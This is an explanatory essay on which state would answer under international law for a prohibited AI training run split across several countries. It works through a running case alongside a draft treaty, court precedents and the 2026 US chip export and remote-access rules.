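# Attributing a prohibited AI training run to a state when firm, compute and staff are dispersed

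## What it means to attribute a training run to a state

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Developers carry it out on large numbers of specialized chips and usually measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Some researchers have proposed a treaty that would forbid runs above a certain size. Such a treaty would bind states rather than companies, so if a company broke the limit, the other parties would have to work out which state was responsible.

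Attribution links the run to a state. It is fairly easy when a company trains a model in its own country, on its own chips, with engineers who live there. But a developer can have its headquarters in one country, rent chips owned by a company from a second and housed in data centers in a third and fourth, and employ its researchers in a fifth. Each of those states had some chance to stop the run, and each can blame the others.

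Few authors have written about this problem directly, so much of the argument must rest on the general international law of state responsibility, treaties on other dangerous technologies, and US chip export rules.

### What a treaty would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, wrote a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans before people know how to control it. The draft is useful here even if one disagrees with that aim, because it contains specific numbers and duties.

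Under Article IV of the draft, each party would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but the state would have to report each one to an international technical body before it began, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the data center would then have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could monitor it from there. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Further training of an existing model, which the draft calls post-training, would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

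These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already over the limit by mid-2025. This matters for attribution because a mid-sized company with a cloud account could commit a violation without a giant secret facility or a government's budget.

Operations are hard to police directly, so the draft also limits chips. Its unit is the H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The draft estimates that 16 H100s, the most allowed outside a declared site, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and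 two years to reach 10^24 if they ran efficiently at 8-bit precision.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and they think any such treaty would need both the United States and China.

The leaders of those two governments met in Washington in September 2026 and parted without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). They did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In October, Salib (2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*) was still discussing how Washington might get Beijing to accept a deal on the pace of AI development. In late November, the two leaders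 agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and China each to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even these warnings require some attribution, because someone has to decide which models count as a country's own, and that is not obvious for a model developed across several countries.

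The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, would not help because it does not cap the size of a training run. It opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

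### A running case

Suppose that the draft's limits are in force, every state involved has joined, and a developer violates the limits. The developer rents 2,000 H100-class chips, half in one country and half in another, and uses them together to train a new model for 23 days. Five states are connected to the run.

| State | Its connection to the run |
|---|---|
| Home state | Headquarters of the developer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain |
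| Owner state | Headquarters of the company that owns the chips and rents them out |
| Host state A | Data center with 1,000 of the chips |
| Host state B | Data center with the other 1,000 |
| Staff state | Workplace of the researchers and engineers who carry out the run |

Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that each one manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the H100's peak. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 23 days come to 1,987,200 seconds, and the totals are:

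- One chip: 4 × 10^14 × 1,987,200 ≈ 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP
- All 2,000 chips: 2,000 × 7.9 × 10^20 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- The 1,000 chips in one host state: 1,000 × 7.9 × 10^20 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The whole run crosses the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the middle of the fifteenth day and ends about 60 percent over it. Neither site's half crosses the threshold, because one site alone would need 29 days to reach it and the developer stops after 23.

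The host states are not blameless, though. Each site passes 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in about seven hours, and its 1,000 chips are more than 60 times the number the draft allows outside declared sites. Officials in each host state therefore had a run on their territory that needed approval, but they could not see from their own side of the border that it was part of a run nobody could lawfully approve.

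To avoid detection, the developer might declare two separate runs of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and hope that inspectors at each site approve what looks like a lawful project. This is risky because both reports go to the same technical body with the training code attached, and the matching code should raise suspicion. Or the developer might declare nothing and hope that nobody notices the chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but that it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are. Each half of the split run would use about 1,000 chips.

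Under the draft's wording, one model with one set of parameters, trained by one process, is most naturally one run, though a lawyer for one of the hosts might argue that there were two, each below the ban's threshold. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), with no condition about location. Its definition of a chip cluster also covers chips in different places if their operators have networked them to perform workloads together.

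The lawyer would do better to dispute the efficiency figure. If the chips ran at only 25 percent of their peak, the whole run would total about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the ban. If they ran at a little over 51 percent, each host would have a prohibited run entirely on its own soil despite the split. So a verifier, meaning whoever checks compliance, cannot establish a violation from the number of chips and the length of the run alone. It also needs to know how efficiently the chips ran and what they were used for. If this had been further training of an existing model, the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply, and each half would be about eight times that limit.

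### Three meanings of attribution

People use the word "attribution" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Factual attribution means establishing which people and companies carried out the run, and where. This is work for inspectors, engineers and intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent ways to confirm that declared uses of chips follow the rules and that nobody is hiding undeclared ones. Some rely on security features in the chips or on devices that monitor them from outside, and others on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for multiple months, and many of the technical ones do not yet exist in tested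 form. The running case, which used 2,000 chips for 23 days, is somewhat small for these methods.

Even if the checking works and the verifier knows both sites, the total FLOP, the name on the cloud account and perhaps the names of the engineers, it still has no state to hold responsible.

Legal attribution means treating conduct as the act of a state under international law. It depends on a rule about which people and companies count as the state or act for it, so more sensors will not establish it. Even when the facts are complete, the conduct may not be attributable to any state under such a rule.

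The decision to accuse is political. A government with the facts and a sound legal case may keep quiet because speaking up would expose a source or wreck a trade negotiation. Another may accuse early, on thin evidence, to stop a run while stopping it still matters. Under Article XI of the draft, any party can raise a concern about another party's possible non-compliance, and a council whose only initial members are the United States and China can rule on it. The complaint has to be directed at a state, and in the running case the accuser has five to choose from and loses time if it chooses badly.

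Force does not have the same limitation. Article XII of the draft would let parties take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against any state or other actor that is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Those actions include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. A party taking such action would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, but could decide later which state is responsible. The two host states would bear the consequences, whoever was at fault. This seems like a good reason to work out the legal question in advance.

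### Whose violation, and was a government behind it?

Between the facts and the law there are two questions about blame, and they are easy to run together.

One question is whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame. The provider may have believed a false description of the work, or it may have helped to write it. If the customer is at fault, the home state and the staff state come under scrutiny. If the provider is at fault, the owner state has to explain its role, as do the hosts that let the provider operate.

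The other question is whether a government was behind a company's violation. A ministry might have ordered the run, paid for it, known about it and done nothing, or learned of it only from the news. This affects whether the state is accused of breaking the limit itself or of failing to stop someone else from breaking it.

Identifying which companies knowingly took part in a run does not establish whether a state instigated it, or vice versa. A verifier could prove that the developer lied to an honest provider without knowing whether officials in the home state had prompted it to. It could also have an intercepted message in which a government asks for the run, but not yet be able to tell which of the companies knew.

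### Conduct and breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general test for state responsibility in 2001. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as a statement of existing law.

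Both elements must be present and concern the same conduct. An army laboratory that trains a huge model is part of the state, but the training breaches no obligation if the state never joined the treaty. If a private company trains the same model in a state that did join, that state has an obligation, but there may be no conduct by the state that breaches it.

Whether there is such conduct depends on what the state promised. In Article IV of the draft, each party promises not to conduct prohibited runs itself and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them.

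To show that the home state broke a promise not to conduct prohibited training runs, an accuser in the running example has to show that the developer's run was the state's own act. International law does not usually treat the conduct of private companies as an act of the state, so the accuser needs evidence that a government was involved.

Under the promise not to permit, the conduct at issue is what officials did or did not do, such as a regulator never asking what 1,000 rented chips were for. A regulator is clearly part of the state, so the first element, attribution, is easy to establish. The dispute is instead about breach, including whether a state "permitted" a run that it knew nothing about, and whether host state A permitted a run above 10^24 FLOP when only half of it took place there.

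It is unclear who was within whose jurisdiction, because "jurisdiction" is not among the twenty terms defined in Article II of the draft. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the word covers more than territory, but not how much more. Each of the five states has a plausible link: the hosts to the buildings, the owner state to the company that rents out the chips, the home state to the parent company, and the staff state to the people who carried out the run. All five are answerable on a broad reading, but possibly none on a narrow one.

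Scher and colleagues saw this problem in Article VIII of their draft, on forbidden research, which lists ways a party must not help such research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, where each state has to prevent the part that happens in its jurisdiction. Article IV, on training runs, has no such list. Perhaps the drafters thought that monitoring every large cluster would make one unnecessary, but it might still be needed for a run split across two monitored clusters.

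The rival answers about who is responsible differ mostly in how they fill that gap. One is that the host state should be responsible, because its police can enter the building and cut the power. Another is that the home state should be, because its law can reach the executives who ordered the run and will probably keep the model. On a stricter view, no state is responsible for the run itself unless it carried out or directed the training. Other proposals would make several states responsible at once, or have the treaty name one of them in advance.

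## The view that the state hosting the computers should answer

A data center is hard to hide and harder to move. It needs a building, a large grid connection and a cooling system, and its owners usually need official permission for them. A researcher can leave the country in an afternoon and a company can move its headquarters with some paperwork, but moving a thousand chips requires physically taking them out of their racks.

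The host state also has a legal power that the other candidates lack. Under international law, one state's police and inspectors may not operate on another's territory without its consent. If the home state or an international inspector wants to enter the building, copy the logs or cut the power, the host has to agree or do the job itself.

Proposals for verifying an AI treaty also mostly start from the buildings that house the computers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues both rely heavily on declared sites. If the state that declares a cluster also had to answer for it, an accuser could bring a case without first working out who owns the developer.

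Host states also profit from data centers. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). It seems fair to expect a government that welcomes that much money to supervise what the investors build.

### The legal basis

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, so the judges inferred that it must have known about the mines, yet it had warned nobody. They relied on a rule that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other states".

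This helps an accuser in a training case, who could have a claim against the host without identifying the company or government behind the run. But the judges refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they lay in its waters, so Britain had to prove knowledge. Since a state's control of its own territory can keep outsiders from getting direct proof, the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. For a data center, that evidence might be that officials licensed the site, approved its grid connection and visited it the month before.

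The run also has to violate a right of another state. A treaty creates such a right among its parties. If the host never joined, the accuser would need another legal basis for the right, which is difficult to find when the model has not yet harmed anyone.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the same court described a duty that starts before the state knows of any wrongdoing. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The judges said that due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm from its territory, requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including monitoring of private operators. A state must assess the environmental effects of a plant that could seriously harm its neighbor before allowing it, and must keep monitoring the plant once it is running. The court found that Uruguay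 had breached its procedural obligations by not informing and consulting Argentina properly before authorizing the mills, but that Argentina had not shown that Uruguay failed in its duty to prevent pollution. A host can therefore break its obligations by skipping a required step, even if no harm follows.

Applied to AI, this might mean that the host reviews a large run before it starts and inspects it while it is under way. But *Pulp Mills* rested on a river treaty between the two countries and on the law of environmental damage, and no court has applied it to training a model. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) points out that lawyers even disagree about whether the general duty of due diligence includes prevention at all. Drafters who want hosts to prevent prohibited runs would do better to write that duty into the treaty than to rely on a court finding it in *Corfu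 Channel*.

### Why the host answers for its own officials

The conduct at issue here is that of officials, as it is under the draft treaty's promise not to permit prohibited runs, so an accuser need not attribute a private company's conduct to a state. Schmid and Erceiş explain why in an article about cyber operations, for which they studied papers by fifteen governments on how international law applies online. The governments wrote at length about when a hacking operation counts as the act of a state, but much less about a state's responsibility for failing to stop one. Some treated due diligence as a kind of fallback outside the ordinary law of state responsibility.

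Schmid and Erceiş think this is a mistake. A state can act, or fail to act, only through its officials. If the law required a ministry to inspect and the ministry did not, the omission is the ministry's. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles treats the conduct of a state's organs, including their omissions, as the state's own.

The remaining dispute is over what the officials should have done. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a host that took every measure required of it is not responsible even if the run succeeds. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations that Schmid and Erceiş quote, counts ineffective measures as an omission if better ones were "reasonably available and practicable".

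Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, would go further and make due diligence a general rule for deciding when a state is responsible for what private actors do. Under that rule, a state that carelessly hosted the computers might be responsible for the training run itself as well as for its own carelessness. This is a proposal for developing the law, so an accuser today would be unwise to build a case on it.

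### What a host can know about a tenant's work

The main objection to the host-state view is that a host may not know what a tenant is computing. Many data centers rent out only space, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the machines. For example, Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a tenant in Malaysian data centers and had imported its own servers and AI chips (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry had visited those data centers, but said the visits were regular monitoring and did not mean it had cleared any company.

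A visitor to such a site can count the racks and read the electricity meter. If the tenant encrypts its files and network links, the visitor will learn little about what the computers are doing. Training a new model and answering questions from millions of users can both keep a thousand chips busy all day.

Under the *Corfu Channel* rule alone, the host state's ignorance would be a good defense. That would also reward officials for not looking, because a ministry that never questioned its tenants would be safer than one that asked and got a worrying answer.

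An agreement can remove that incentive by requiring the host to find out what its tenants are running. The host would outlaw operating a large cluster without a license, and would grant one only if the tenant disclosed what it planned to run and let inspectors check. A tenant could still encrypt its work to protect it from competitors and thieves, but it would lose its electricity if it hid the work from inspectors. The accuser would then have to show only that a large cluster ran without approval, and the host would have to explain why its officials allowed it.

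The approval procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues already does most of this. It gives the technical work to an international body, which seems wise because training code is among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and few developers would want to share it with every government that hosts their computers. The host state would find the clusters, let the inspectors in and switch off whatever they had not approved.

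A tenant can still cheat by showing inspectors one program and running another. If the host did everything the agreement required and the tenant deceived everyone, the host has not broken its duty. An accuser who still wants to hold a state responsible has to make the case against a different one.

### What host governments have said and done

Several governments have had to explain what foreign companies do with American chips in their territory. This is the closest the host-state view has come to a test, since no government has yet had to answer for a training run under a treaty.

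The explanations came after reports that Megaspeed had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. The company denies this (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Days later, in November 2026, the United States announced a rule requiring export licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with further limits on data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

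Malaysia and Singapore both said that they do not enforce other countries' export controls, but that companies may not use either country to get around those controls. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry referred specifically to controls that other countries impose unilaterally. That qualification matters because a limit in a treaty that Malaysia had joined would be Malaysia's own obligation.

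Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export or re-export high-performance US AI chips, or to ship them through the country. A foreign company needs no permit to import the chips, and the rules don't cover how it uses them.

Malaysia's government moved closer to controlling who may compute on its territory after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that the country's investment agency was preparing to advise every data center operator there not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. But the names came from an American list, and the advice applied to the companies regardless of what they were running. Malaysia also had to correct some reports that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was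 in Malaysia, when it is an Indonesian subsidiary.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would go along with US conditions on American firms but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was talking about investment and chip production, so it is unclear what Malaysia would say about a foreign company that only wants to train a model.

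Singapore has gone further in letting outsiders check. Its police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, and US officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed's premises that June. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to facilitate more such checks. It also reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, so sales records may be a poor guide to which state hosts the computers.

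Even a cooperative host state depends on others for information. Singapore's prime minister admitted that the country does not fully know where the chips end up. Asked whether Washington had helped enough, the prime minister replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). Malaysia publicly urged Nvidia to be open about its dealings with Megaspeed, according to the headline of Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026).

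Elsewhere in the region, a Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centers, and Indonesia said it was reviewing the US rule. Earlier in 2026, Ang writes, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI requested. They found unused server racks with the chips missing.

This partly supports the host-state view, since these governments can enter buildings, count racks and tell landlords to refuse a tenant. But they used those powers to trace chips, mostly under American pressure, and none accepted responsibility for what a tenant trains.

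### What to expect of a small state

International law expects less due diligence from poorer states, but does not exempt them from the duty. The International Law Commission took this view in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered a United States accusation that Nicaragua had let weapons cross its territory to rebels in El Salvador. The judges observed that if the United States could not stop the traffic with its extensive resources, Nicaragua could hardly have done so with far smaller ones. A host state accused of missing a hidden training run could make the same argument if American intelligence had missed it too.

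Most host states could probably visit the sites. In November 2026, Malaysia had 55 data centers in operation out of 117 approved projects. If all 117 opened, visiting each one monthly would take 1,404 visits a year. A team making one visit per working day could manage about 230, so seven teams would be enough. They would cost little compared with the 123.5 billion ringgit of investment.

Qualified inspectors are scarce, because they need to understand distributed training well enough to notice when the code does not match the description of the work, and people who can do that command high salaries at AI companies. A small state could reasonably leave these inspections to the international body, but it should still know where its large clusters are and who rents them, and be able to cut their power within hours of a credible warning.

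A government that cannot manage even that much can choose not to host large clusters. A much lower standard for poor hosts would attract the developers who want to avoid supervision, as lax ship registries attract shipowners. Keeping the standard may seem harsh, since it would keep the industry in countries that are already rich, but international help with inspections seems a better answer than a lower standard.

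### Applying the view to the running case

Suppose the developer in the running case declares nothing. Each host then has an undeclared cluster and an unapproved run on its territory. With cooling, 1,000 H100s draw roughly 1.5 megawatts. A grid company could easily overlook that load, but the operator of the building could not. If a host never required operators to report clusters of this size, it has failed its duty, and an accuser has a good case against it.

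However, each host state is answerable only for an unapproved run below the ban's threshold. The accuser could win against both states and still have no ruling that any state permitted a prohibited run.

If the developer declares two separate projects and inspectors approve both, the hosts are in an even stronger position. They required approval, and the developer obtained it by lying. The international body had both reports and failed to connect them, so the hosts can fairly say the mistake was not theirs.

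The host could improve its license by requiring every tenant to say whether its chips will work together with chips in another country, and could pass the answer on to the international body. The two halves of the run have to exchange updates throughout training, so a tenant who answered "no" would have to explain the heavy traffic between the sites.

A warning would also change the hosts' legal position. If the international body tells host state A about the other half on the tenth day, A knows from then on, and every day it leaves the power on counts against it, even under the narrow *Corfu Channel* rule.

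Cutting the power in A alone would not keep the run under the limit of 10^24 FLOP. By the end of the tenth day, the whole run has used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1,000 chips in host state B add about 3.5 × 10^22 a day, so they would carry the run past the limit late on the nineteenth day. Without the cut, it would cross in the middle of the fifteenth.

If both host states cut the power on the tenth day, the run stops before it reaches the ban's limit. But developers routinely save copies of a model as it trains, and this developer could send the latest copy to a third country, rent another 1,000 chips there and cross the limit nine days later.

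## The view that the developer's home state should answer

A developer keeps the same home state when it moves a half-trained model from one country to another. This is the main attraction of holding the home state responsible. In the running case, each host state had only half of the run on its territory, but the home state is connected to all of it because the company that ordered both halves has its headquarters there. An accuser could therefore bring one case about the whole run.

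The people who chose to break the limit also worked at headquarters. They set the budget and decided to split the work between two sites. The data center operators earn the same rent whatever the customer trains, while the developer keeps the model. The developer's home state will probably tax the profits and may also gain a military or economic advantage.

The home state can order the directors to stop the run everywhere, though it cannot send police into a foreign data center. If the directors refuse, it can prosecute them or freeze the company's accounts at home. Unlike a power cut in the two host states, the order would still bind the company if it tried to resume the run in a third country.

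All of this depends on knowing which state is the company's home, and lawyers have more than one way to decide that.

### Incorporation or headquarters

The leading judgment on the nationality of companies is the International Court of Justice's 1970 decision in Barcelona Traction. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries, but its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom it said were Belgian. The International Court rejected the claim. It held that any wrong was done to the company, and that the right to complain belonged to the state where the company was incorporated and had its registered office, which was Canada.

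This test is easy to apply, because anyone can look up where a company is incorporated. But the place of incorporation may have little to do with who runs the business. The parent companies of Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology groups, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, although their headquarters are in Shenzhen and Hangzhou. If incorporation decided which state answers for a training run, an accuser with evidence against either company would have to take it to the British government.

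US chip export rules classify a company by where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Tencent and Alibaba are therefore Chinese under these rules. Barcelona Traction would probably have been Belgian, since Belgium said that a Belgian holding company owned most of its shares.

International law has moved a little in the same direction. In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception to the incorporation rule. If a company does no substantial business where it is incorporated, is controlled by nationals of another state, and has both its management and its financial control in that state, the Commission would treat that state as the company's home.

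*Barcelona Traction* dealt with which state may bring a claim for a company that has been harmed, and did not decide who must answer for harm that a company causes. No international court has made it a general rule that a state entitled to make claims for a company must also take some responsibility for it, though such a rule might seem fair. Treaty drafters can therefore use either place of incorporation or headquarters as the test, and headquarters seems better if the aim is to reach the people who make the decisions.

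### How the US test developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on AI chips. Its strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 members of the group as of January 2025.

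A Chinese cloud company could avoid controls based only on a shipment's destination by building a data center in another country and having the chips delivered there. BIS responded in November 2023 with the headquarters test. An exporter now needed a license, wherever the data center was, if it knew that the chips were going to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces the test's history in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

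In January 2025, BIS moved the headquarters test for the more powerful controlled chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in its last days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, which left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied.

BIS answered a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, that the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. Hogan Lovells point out that the test had also become stricter, because an exporter could now break the rule without knowing who the customer's parent company was. But BIS let genuine data center operators keep using chips they might have received without the required license, at least until further notice.

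Even then, a Chinese developer that could not buy chips for its own data center in Malaysia could rent the same chips in someone else's data center. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring remote access under the export control laws, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

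### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

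*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives a company from Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Companies count if they meet the headquarters test. Access through a middleman also counts, and BIS will judge each license application on its merits.

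"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, this threshold applies to a single data center or to the combined total of several linked ones. Data centers count as linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

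The rule's knowledge requirement covers more than certainty, because US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions, though a host state might be able to under *Corfu Channel*. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Tang (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centers abroad must identify their end users if they serve companies from those countries.

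A seller may have had no way to foresee how its chips would be used, for example if a data center bought them for Thai banks and found a Chinese customer two years later. The rule therefore treats the change of use as a new event that needs a license. The owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get that license, even if they had no part in the original sale.

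Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products that an online shop displays or the posts in a social media feed, are exempt. BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Ardent (2026), in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, adds that the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. The exemption raises the same difficulty as the host-state view. Somebody still has to find out what the chips are computing, because a developer that wanted to hide a training run might well call it a recommender system.

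Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be put on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled goods, or temporarily banned from receiving exports.

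### Converting the limit into a training run

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule capped many countries at 790,000,000 TPP. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that cap at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. This works out to about 15,800 TPP each, consistent with the calculation above.

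The new limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the running case's 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip:

- 760 chips: 760 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (3.04 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days

The developer in the running case rents 2,000 chips, or about 31.6 million TPP, which is more than two and a half times the limit. Each site's 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, so either site would exceed the limit alone. If the developer spread the chips evenly over three sites, each would have about 10.6 million TPP and fall below the limit, but the total would still count if the sites were linked. The sites would exchange updates throughout training, so their operators would struggle to argue that they were not sharing resources. They might do better to contest the other parts of the definition,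 such as whether the sites replicated data "as a unified whole".

A bigger weakness of the rule as a model for a treaty is that TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the limit, although it can perform only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A company that rents 750 stays under the limit but can pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, and it could split those days between two countries. A treaty would need to count each company's total operations over time and across all its sites.

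The US rule also treats identical runs differently depending on the developer's home state. In the running case, the chip company would need a license to supply the computing power if that state were China, but this part of the rule would not apply if it were Switzerland.

The same preference appears in the rule's license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, where Washington sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the required reports are filed. Washington seems to trust its own control over an American company in Malaysia more than Malaysia's control over other companies there. This is a good argument for the home-state view because the US government has the most experience of tracking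 these chips.

### Counting shares

A company's headquarters may reveal little about who owns it. BIS has a separate rule about ownership, the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the rule automatically extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any company in which they owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

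If one listed company owns 30 percent of a developer and another owns 25 percent, neither has a majority, but the rule covers the developer because together they own 55 percent. The rule also applies through a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a developer, the rule covers both, even though the listed company's indirect share of the developer is 25 percent.

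The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS arranged for it to return automatically when the year was up, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

The timing suggests a connection with trade talks. On the same day, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for another two months, as part of implementing what the two countries had agreed in their latest consultations (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). A verifier could not rely on an ownership test that two governments can suspend while they negotiate, though the governments may find that option useful.

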